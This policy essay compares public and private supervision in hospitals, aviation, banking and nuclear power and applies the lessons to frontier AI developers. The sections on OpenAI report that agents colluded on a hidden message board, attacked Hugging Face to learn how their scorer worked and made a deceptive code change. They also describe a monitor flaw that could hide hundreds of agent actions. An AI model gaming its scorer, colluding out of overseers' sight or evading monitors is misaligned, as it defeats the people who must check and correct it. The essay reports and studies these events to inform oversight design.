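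Hospitals provide the best direct comparison of results. To receive payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, a hospital can either have state officials inspect it or choose and pay a private accreditor. Lam and colleagues (2018) compared outcomes for more than four million patients. At accredited hospitals, 10.2% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions.

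Government surveyors also re-inspect a sample of accredited hospitals and find many problems that the accreditors miss. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reported on 500 such re-inspections. State surveyors had found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the main private accreditor had missed them at 123 of those. Even so, patients at accredited hospitals fared no worse. Some of the rules may matter little for survival, or the hospitals that choose accreditation may have been better to begin with.

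### Boeing's own staff as certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees make some of its decisions about whether a design meets the rules. Since 2009, Boeing has run its own unit for this work. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit and about 45 FAA staff oversaw it. Boeing picked and paid the employees, who were supposed to act for the FAA when they certified something. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

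Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software that Boeing had added reacted to a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's engineers were not fully informed of that change, and that the FAA had handed much of the certification work back to Boeing.

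The FAA then made a serious error that did not involve Boeing's unit. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying until after the second crash.

In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the members of the company's unit individually and to review critical design features itself before delegating them. It also introduced penalties for managers who interfere with the unit's members. But FAA staff also missed a fault in an Alaska Airlines MAX that they certified themselves. A few months later, in January 2024, a panel blew off that aircraft in flight because workers had left out four bolts. In September 2025, the agency let Boeing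 issue some certificates again.

American airlines also had an excellent safety record while manufacturers did a large share of the certification work, with no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. Better pilot training, equipment and maintenance could explain that record.

### The conditions that separate better from worse outcomes

Neither public nor private inspectors did better overall across these industries. The most useful evidence on why some private schemes do better than others comes from car emissions tests in New York. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed about 28 million tests by private garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and customers were less likely to return to a garage that had failed their car. Competition led garages to be lenient even though the state had set a numerical standard.

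| Condition | Main evidence | How strong it is | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't select its checker | Gujarat's audits; Nestlé's visit to Blakely | Strong for measurements that someone can repeat, though Gujarat changed several things at once; only cases elsewhere | No |
| Officials re-check the work | Port inspections; repeat hospital surveys | Moderate, because officials choose some targets for risk | No |
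| Leniency doesn't win business | New York garages; English and Australian building | Strong for garages; mostly testimony for building | Partly |
| Checkers pay for bad work | *Erika*, *Prestige* and New Zealand's leaky homes | Weak and mixed | Barely |
| Inspectors can measure compliance with a relevant standard | Gas and electrical work; chicken plants; Jensen Farms | Moderate, with no controlled test | Partly |

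Frontier developers still choose their assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. This would resemble the EU's audits of classification societies, but AI would still have no equivalent of the port inspector, who checks the ship as well as its paperwork. An official could fill that role by comparing a developer's own records for a random month with the auditor's reports. Catastrophes are too rare to show which auditors are lenient, so supervisors would need a more frequent measure, as detentions are in shipping. They could use missed tests.

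Evaluators compete little on leniency for now because there are so few of them, but that may change. Brundage and colleagues want many more audit firms, along with standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Evidence from the New York garages suggests that the order of these reforms matters. If the number of firms grows while developers still choose their auditor, an evaluator that insists on a delay will be easier to replace.

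Liability is probably the least promising condition for AI. Even in shipping, where victims could identify the classification society that had passed the ship, one court awarded large damages and another awarded none. Most AI evaluators are too small to pay for a serious accident, so victims could struggle to collect damages, as New Zealand's homeowners did. Insuring evaluators might help, since insurers would have their own reason to check the work, but they may withdraw when losses grow.

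Only some parts of AI standards can be measured, such as whether a required test took place before a launch. The melon audit is a warning that a developer could score well while ignoring a danger that its safety framework does not yet cover.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit systems to see when American public bodies do the checking themselves. Officials were more involved where information was sensitive, risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and outsiders could suffer serious harm. For radio equipment, by contrast, private bodies do the checks and officials only oversee them. Frontier AI has all four features, so Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. They would leave more of the governance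 and security audits to private firms under public oversight.

Stein and colleagues' study describes who does what and does not measure how well it works. It lists aircraft certification among the systems with heavy public involvement, although Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the MAX. Their division of labour is also weak in leaving governance audits to private firms, because a back-check can't settle the conclusions of these audits and the choice of auditor therefore matters most for them. They also suggest appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise, which would help most with governance audits.

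## Confidentiality, candor and access to information

Whoever appoints an AI developer's examiner, most of the information the examiner needs is in the developer's records or known to its employees. American banking law encourages banks to share such information with their examiners by protecting its confidentiality.

### What banks and examiners may not reveal

Confidential supervisory information is the legal term for most of what passes between a bank and its examiners, including examination reports, ratings, written findings, the bank's replies and anything the bank prepares for the examiners. The Federal Reserve's rules exclude documents that a bank writes for its own business, so a bank may show anyone its spreadsheet of expected loan losses. An examiner's letter about the spreadsheet, however, belongs to the Federal Reserve. The bank may share that letter with its directors, its staff,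 and outside lawyers and auditors who accept the restrictions, but not with investors, journalists or another bank, even if the letter is favourable.

Examiners must also keep supervisory information confidential. In 2014 Goldman Sachs discovered that an employee it had hired from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was getting confidential documents from a former colleague there. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's regulator and later $36 million to the Federal Reserve.

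The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but its eighth exemption lets agencies withhold records related to the examination of financial institutions. Courts read the exemption broadly and have applied it even to records about banks that had already closed.

Judges have developed a separate protection that applies in lawsuits, the bank examination privilege. It belongs to the agency, so a bank can't waive it. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held in 1992 that the privilege protects examiners' opinions and recommendations but not purely factual information, and that a judge can override it for good cause, for example if the case is serious and the evidence isn't available elsewhere.

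Examiners may also want to read the legal advice a bank has received. A company that shows its lawyer's advice to an outsider usually loses the right to withhold it from everyone else. In 2006 Congress made an exception for banks, so a bank can now give a privileged document to its supervisor and still refuse to give it to someone suing the bank.

### What an auditor can't promise

An outside auditor gets access through the engagement letter and can't compel a company to hand over a document. The auditor's promise of confidentiality is also weaker than an examiner's. In 1984 the Supreme Court let the IRS obtain an auditor's working papers, reasoning that an auditor who certifies public accounts owes a duty to the public.

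Most American courts hold that a company waives attorney-client privilege when it shows its lawyer's advice to its auditor. Material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit has a separate protection, which can survive disclosure to an auditor, according to a 2010 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

AI developers have less protection than banks when they show privileged documents to private evaluators or government supervisors. Suppose a developer's lawyers write a memo on whether an AI agent's escape broke the law. If the developer shows the memo to an evaluator, anyone who sues may be able to get it. Showing it to a new AI agency could have the same result, because the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 2012 that a company can't waive privilege for the government alone. An AI supervisor that wanted to read such memos would probably need a statute like the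 one that preserves privilege when banks share documents with their supervisors.

### Does secrecy make companies more open?

Agencies and judges defend these rules by arguing that companies tell their supervisors more when what they say stays secret. Some premises of this candor argument are much better supported than others.

Companies know things that an examiner can't simply demand, even in banking, where firms must answer examiners' questions and lying to them is a crime. An examiner can ask for any loan file, but a manager who privately worries that a whole class of loans is going bad can keep quiet if no examiner asks about it.

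It also assumes that publicity would hurt the company. This is clearly true of banks, which can fail when depositors hear that they are weak. An AI developer has no depositors, but customers, investors, rivals and people who might sue could still harm it. Some of that harm, such as customers taking their business elsewhere, is a reasonable response to bad safety practices.

The premise with the least evidence is that companies would say less to supervisors if they expected publication. Agencies and courts mostly assert it. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) studied a 1989 law that made American banking agencies publish their formal enforcement orders. Afterwards the agencies issued more orders, acted sooner and relied more on signs of trouble that outsiders could also see, and the orders contained more boilerplate. Publication seems to have made supervisors tougher and less frank, but the study doesn't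 measure what banks told them.

The evidence is better for individuals. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of an agency that could take away their licences. The next year it arranged for NASA to collect the reports and remove the names. People in aviation have since filed more than two million reports, and NASA publishes many of them without identifying the reporters. This suggests that candor often requires much less secrecy than banking law provides.

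Finally, the gain in candor has to outweigh what the public loses. The Federal Reserve published its letters to Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed. Outsiders seldom learn of problems that examiners caught in time, or of problems they missed that happened to do no damage, so they can't tell whether supervisors are usually good at the job.

Outsiders sometimes learn what happens in confidential supervision only because somebody breaks the rules. Carmen Segarra, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations before she was dismissed in 2012. In excerpts that journalists broadcast in 2014, her colleagues sounded reluctant to confront Goldman Sachs. She said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman. The New York Fed denied it, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

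Secrecy can also hide excessive pressure from supervisors. In 2022 and 2023, the FDIC sent letters asking banks to pause or limit cryptocurrency business, and the banks couldn't publish them. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase obtained copies through a research firm it hired, which sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and a judge told the FDIC to redo its heavy redactions. In February 2025, under new leadership, the agency released 175 documents about its supervision of banks' cryptocurrency business. That October, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models behind its annual stress tests, which estimate banks' losses in an imagined recession. Both steps exposed more of the supervisors' conduct, but neither let a bank publish its examination findings.

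### Public and private reviews of nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have both public and confidential reviews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its safety inspection reports, including the colour-coded rating of each finding, but withholds details of security weaknesses that an attacker could use. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident and still funds, reviews each plant about every two years. A team that includes staff from other companies' plants visits the site, watches people work and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO gives the confidential report to the plant's owner and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives. The plants' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

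Commission staff can read INPO's reviews but don't publish them. A public-interest group sued to obtain other INPO reports on plant incidents, which the institute had given the commission voluntarily. In 1992 an appeals court let the commission keep them secret because INPO didn't normally release such material. The commission had argued that publishing the reports would make future ones less candid.

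Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one, but the commission and INPO were both active throughout, so neither can take sole credit. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had privately criticized management for years without success. The commission shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and top executives left. In his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees concluded that the institute's influence depended on having the commission behind it.

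The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its inspection reports, but its inspectors still learn about problems by reading the reports that workers file. INPO keeps its reviews confidential, which adds blunt criticism from peers. AI developers would find this kind of review harder to copy because they worry that evaluators will pass their secrets to rivals, whereas most electric utilities had little reason to fear losing customers by letting in a visiting engineer.

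### What a reviewer of an AI developer needs to see

A reviewer checking whether a developer skipped a safety test needs launch records, test logs, internal messages and interviews with staff, but not access to the model. A reviewer studying whether a model deceives its developers needs access to the model, including unfinished versions and the raw chain of thought.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators get, by default, the same access as employees who do similar work, plus anything else they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe current access as something companies grant at their discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time.

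OpenAI's agreements this year show how much the terms vary. Redwood Research, which appears in two of them, is another AI safety research organization.

| Reviewer and subject | Time | What the reviewers could see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, the Hugging Face attack | Six days in July and August | About 1,300 agent transcripts; the agents' messages; nine researchers | OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information |
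| METR and Redwood, the system that monitors agents | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code and documents; some technical staff | Escorts on site; only a broad summary made public |
| Transluce, alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected evaluations; many transcripts | OpenAI decides on further requests; no published results on internal-only models |
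| Apollo Research, models that subvert control | Four months, with a team of six | Models during training, evaluation and internal deployment | OpenAI can withhold information and choose which staff they meet |

The review of OpenAI's monitoring system found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The company could redact the public summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. There is good reason to delay publishing a flaw in a monitoring system, since an agent might read about it, but that reason mostly disappears once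 someone confirms the repair.

The later agreements allow more openness about their limits. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency". Readers can then at least see what the evidence doesn't cover. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get Transluce's full findings.

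Some access limits protect the model's weights from theft. Reviewers of OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, used devices that never left the building. Security measures can also remove evidence, as when OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved in the July attack, so METR could not question it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a single body with access to every developer's unreleased models would become a prime target for spies. They suggest publishing ratings, sharing detailed findings only with the developer and classifying the most dangerous details. Reviewing risk governance carries a much smaller risk of theft because most of the work doesn't require access to the weights, but test logs and transcripts may still reveal how a company trains its models.

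Documents that developers send to a state may also be subject to public-records requests. California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of companies' assessments of internal use, from the state's public-records law. Elsewhere a developer may have to rely on general exemptions for trade secrets. Those should protect a training method, but perhaps not minutes showing that a manager waived a test, because the minutes would be embarrassing but not commercially valuable. California's exemption also does less than the banking rules. It keeps the public from obtaining these documents through records requests, but it doesn't give the developer's legal advice the protection that banks have, or prevent the developer from publishing its own copies.

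### Six days inside OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood, was under contract to METR. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked.

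OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in, so the sample was poorly suited to showing what the other agents had done. The investigators noted in a draft that their data was incomplete, and on the last visit OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search. Returning to ask for more evidence made a large difference, but they depended on OpenAI to invite them back.

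METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. They covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid it. The scope excluded the cause of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs and the later compromise of its own systems. METR had estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. In six days, METR established much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had broken its own rules, as California now alleges.

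The investigators could not read all the evidence in that time, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of text). They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attackers. The analysis agents made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' view of their own behaviour. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

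METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their text noted it.

The evaluators also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Their disclosure is unusually honest, and it is good evidence that voluntary access influences what evaluators write. An examiner with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

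### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to revoke it.

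Korbak, one of three AI safety researchers fired by OpenAI, suspected that the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators.

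OpenAI gives a quite different account. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

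Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has real secrets to protect, and it may have evidence that it can't fairly publish. But a company that wants staff to cooperate with evaluators should tell them in writing what they may share, and tell anyone it dismisses which rule they broke. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expected the episode to chill speech whatever the truth was, which seems right. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would pull back from METR, but that has not happened so far. In November OpenAI gave METR two new assessments, although it acknowledged, according to Mother Jones, that their scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

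Federal law protects bank employees who report possible violations to a banking agency, and nuclear regulations bar plant owners from punishing workers who raise safety concerns. SB 53 gives some safety staff at AI developers similar protection when they report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities. OpenAI's own policy prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. METR is not a government agency, so an employee who talks to it must rely mainly on the company's permission.

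Legal protection doesn't guarantee that people will want to talk to officials. Leicht, who wants the government to require access for private evaluators, expects that a safety team would leave the table if government experts sat down, and that a chat channel would go quiet if they joined. Private evaluators, he says, already know the staff. He may be right about the first few months, but bank employees talk to examiners every day, and evaluators' familiarity with the staff can also lead to capture.

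The hypothetical engineer who objected to the skipped test could discuss the test with Apollo only with OpenAI's knowledge, but could take the closed ticket directly to the California Attorney General. OpenAI's policy names the Attorney General's office.

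## Whether governments can hire people able to supervise AI developers

A legal right to read a developer's launch records is of little use to an agency if none of its staff can understand them. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, at salaries governments rarely match. Private evaluators recruit from the same small group.

### The public bodies and what they pay

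Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and researches ways to make them safer. DSIT, the technology department that houses it, says in its 2025 to 2026 accounts that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

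Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, evaluates models that developers volunteer. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, gives its budget as $15 million, while Mint reports $10 million. Even the higher figure is about a sixth of AISI's budget. Sexton, who advises on AI at the Washington think tank Third Way, says people across the political spectrum consider CAISI understaffed, and he wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year.

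The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them promote research and investment or coordinate policy rather than supervise companies. American state offices are only getting started. New York has put its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already employs bank and insurance examiners. California relies on its Attorney General, whose office has mostly lawyers for this kind of work. This difference in staff could matter. A 2019 comparison by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, reproduced by Stein and colleagues, counted the people at federal agencies who monitor companies and the lawyers who work alongside them. Monitors made up more than 90% of the combined total at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but 3% at the Federal Trade Commission, which mostly investigates and sues.

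The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff outside the usual government scale for digital jobs. According to its *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement from August 2026, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Nearly half of the top figure is a "technical allowance" added to an ordinary salary of £74,605, and the generous pension contribution applies only to the ordinary salary. The top figure is a little under $200,000, roughly the ceiling for most American federal employees. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to run its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 plus shares.

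AISI's pay scale also isn't keeping up. An earlier advertisement, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, had the same £145,000 maximum. Since then, the ordinary salary has risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount.

More than 100 technical people have taken these jobs anyway. The advertised benefits are early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish and a direct line to the Prime Minister's office. An examiner's job would offer fewer of these benefits, since examiners can't publish their findings and spend more time on records than on research.

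### Ways to hire faster, and their side effects

Governments have several ways around ordinary hiring rules. For example, Congress gave the bank agencies special pay authority in 1989, so the OCC can pay examiners more than most federal employees with similar duties. OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law would give CAISI flexible hiring powers like those Congress created for its semiconductor programme. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on that proposal, Khan (2026) replies that such powers speed up hiring but don't close the pay gap.

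Through secondments, employers temporarily lend staff to the government. Britain's technology department has looked for 25 outside experts to join it for a year, according to Computer Weekly. This works for a biologist from a university, but an engineer on loan from OpenAI could hardly examine OpenAI, and Anthropic would object to letting a competitor's employee read its training plans. If only five companies need examining, a person who can't work on two of them is much less useful. Contractors raise the same problem when their firms also work for developers.

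Fixed terms make a public job easier to accept, but staff leave just as they become useful. An AISI job advertisement, reposted by Tech Nation as *Cyber Security researcher*, asks recruits to stay for at least 24 months, and an examiner might spend half of that time learning how one developer works.

Security vetting shrinks the pool further. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* reproduces an AISI advertisement for work on chemical and biological risks. The job requires the highest level of British clearance, which is largely restricted to UK nationals. Frontier AI research draws people worldwide, so the nationality restriction rules out many good candidates.

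People already move between government institutes, AI developers and outside evaluators. Jade Leung, whose promotion the UK government announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026), used to work at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed this autumn, Tomek Korbak had previously worked at the AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research.

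Khan thinks a revolving door between government and AI developers is almost unavoidable, because the necessary expertise barely exists outside the developers. She would manage it with recusal rules and waiting periods, which OpenAI's proposal does not include. Those rules can also make hiring harder, since a two-year ban on joining a developer is a lot to ask of somebody who has already accepted a third of the salary developers pay.

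### How many people would it take?

Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 how many public staff AI auditing would need. They counted the officials who audit companies, or who oversee private auditors, in several American industries. Then they divided each count by the industry's revenue and multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the American advanced-AI industry.

| Industry | Officials counted | Officials per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to AI |
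|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 29 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 11 | 14 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 7 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 0.2 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 2 | About 0 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff, because AI resembles industries with serious dangers and a few dominant companies. That is plausible, but their figures support little more than a guess. The count for company accounts includes two SEC officials who oversee the PCAOB but leaves out the PCAOB's own staff, who number in the hundreds. The nuclear figure is scaled up from a tiny market and seems to contain an error, since the paper's 36 officials and $0.36 billion of revenue work out to 100 officials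 per billion dollars, not 67. Revenue is also a strange measure of supervisory work. If the industry's sales quadrupled, the method would call for four times as many officials even if there were still only five companies to examine. They acknowledge this weakness and call their figures a first approximation.

They also asked people in the field how much work auditing one major model would take. Eleven people from AI developers, government audit teams, universities and nonprofits replied. The respondents thought that if the risks were high, four kinds of model test would each need 10 to 100 people for a month: expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, tests of what a model tends to do unprompted, studies of how people use it, and studies of its wider effects. By their estimates, the four tests together would take 40 to 400 person-months, and the governance audit would take roughly 5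 to 40 person-weeks, about a fortieth as much.

The estimates probably overstate the gap between the work needed to audit governance and to test models, because the governance audit they cover consists mostly of documenting a company's roles, procedures and risk register. Reading messages, interviewing staff and tracing individual launches would take much longer. Still, the estimates suggest that a government could examine how developers run themselves with far fewer people than it would need to test all their models.

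The banking comparison allows a simpler sum. The Federal Reserve's 15 to 20 dedicated staff per large bank in 2014, applied to five developers, would mean 75 to 100 examiners. Suppose they share 40 specialists, five in each of eight fields:

- cyberattacks
- biology and chemistry
- model behaviour
- training methods
- computing infrastructure
- information security
- data analysis
- accident investigation

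Another 20 to 25 managers, lawyers and support staff would bring the total to between 135 and 165. At $350,000 a person, including pensions, offices and other overheads, 150 people would cost about $53 million a year. CAISI's $15 million budget would pay for about 43 people.

The Federal Reserve figure could be too low for AI because it leaves out examiners whom the OCC and other agencies assigned to the same banks. It could also be too high because the largest banks employ far more people than most AI developers. With ten developers, the dedicated teams alone would need 150 to 200 people, and that estimate includes only a few specialists who test models. Testing ten major models a year would take another 30 to 330 full-time testers, based on the respondents' estimates, so the decision to test every model affects the agency's size more than anything in the banking comparison.

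AI tools could cut the reading, as they did for METR's investigators at OpenAI, though those investigators also had to check the tools' mistakes.

### Public teams can test models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that a government team can do technical work at the frontier. It gets several models before their release, and its cyber specialists evaluated Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. In a separate 2026 comparison, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Anyone deciding how much time safeguards on closed models give the public before open-weight models catch up needs an estimate like this, and no developer is a neutral source for it.

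The institute also co-wrote a study in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants, on how AI models persuade people. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, and private evaluators use it too.

It does this without legal powers over the developers, and the companies could end the agreements that give it early access. Public money does not entirely remove this dependence on the companies. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised £200 million in credits to use their models at a separate government laboratory for biological threats, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*.

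AISI has nevertheless criticised the industry in general. In a letter to the Prime Minister in November, it said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Saying this about one named company would be harder, because that company controls access to its next model.

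The government keeps adding to the institute's work. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other countries, and said it would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

### Examining governance takes other skills

None of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) published work shows that the institute can examine how a company is run. In October 2026, almost all the roles advertised on its job page were in research and engineering. Someone who can get a model to reveal a dangerous ability may not know how to interview a team lead who is reluctant to discuss a missing test.

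Examining a company's governance takes years to learn, and the OCC needs about five to turn a new recruit into a fully commissioned bank examiner. But the skills are more common than AI expertise, and people who have them earn less. According to average salaries that Stein and colleagues collected from job sites in 2024, an American financial accountant earned $85,000 to $95,000, a cybersecurity specialist about $120,000 and a deep-learning engineer $150,000 to $182,000. Leading AI developers pay far above that average, which widens the gap. An agency can offer competitive pay when it recruits governance examiners from banks, accounting firms, nuclear plants and accident-investigation agencies.

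People disagree about how much technical knowledge such an examiner needs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should include every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. That would make governance audits nearly as hard to staff as model tests, and it seems too strict. The examiner in the invented case finds the skipped cyber test by comparing two dates, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

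Chiodo's rule fits the harder question of whether a test was done well. A team could run the cyber test on time but give the model poor tools or stop after a few attempts, and the result would look reassuring. Only someone who has run such tests is likely to notice, so the sum above includes a pool of specialists for the examiners to call on.

Chiodo is more persuasive about access to people. He says that giving an auditor a million documents achieves no more than giving them none. This is a reason to hire examiners who know whom to ask, which people learn mostly by working in companies.

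### Private evaluators have the same shortage

METR and Apollo Research are much smaller than AISI. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI, equal to about a third of the staff it had in January. METR is somewhat larger, but it had already taken on four reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 when OpenAI gave it two more in November, and it has to fit its own research around them. The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors, arranged METR's largest publicly announced funding, about $17 million in 2024. AISI spends several times as much every year.

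Nonprofit evaluators can pay more than the civil service and hire more quickly. But they face the same shortage of qualified people, and an evaluator that expands by recruiting from AISI doesn't increase the number of testers in the country. Khan makes a similar objection to OpenAI's plan for yearly audits, arguing that there are hardly any qualified auditors, so the government would have to create a pool of them by certifying and funding private firms. She thinks that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, officials might be able to do the work themselves sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

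Each of the Big Four accounting firms employs hundreds of thousands of people worldwide, and their auditors know how to draw a sample, follow a transaction through a company and keep a file that an inspector can check. The firms could probably start checking launch dates, approvals and access records within months. But they would struggle to judge whether a model test was thorough, and would have to hire the same scarce specialists as everyone else to do so.

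The big accounting firms also do business with the developers. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT to companies, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to about 470,000 of its staff. A strict rule against such ties could leave a developer with few big firms to choose from to audit it.

### What a different design would change

Some of these shortages exist under any design, while others depend on who employs the checkers.

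| Shortage | With private auditors | With public examiners |
|---|---|---|
| People who can test frontier models | Remains; firms compete for the same few hundred | Remains; agencies compete for them too |
| Competitive pay | Largely cured, if clients or donors pay enough | Eased by special pay authority |
| Speed of hiring | Largely cured | Eased by special hiring authority |
| Specialists in narrow fields | Worse; every firm needs its own | Eased; one team can serve every developer |
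| Secret knowledge about weapons | Worse; few staff have clearance | Eased, if other agencies share it |
| People trained to examine governance | Eased by accounting firms | Eased by recruits from other regulators |

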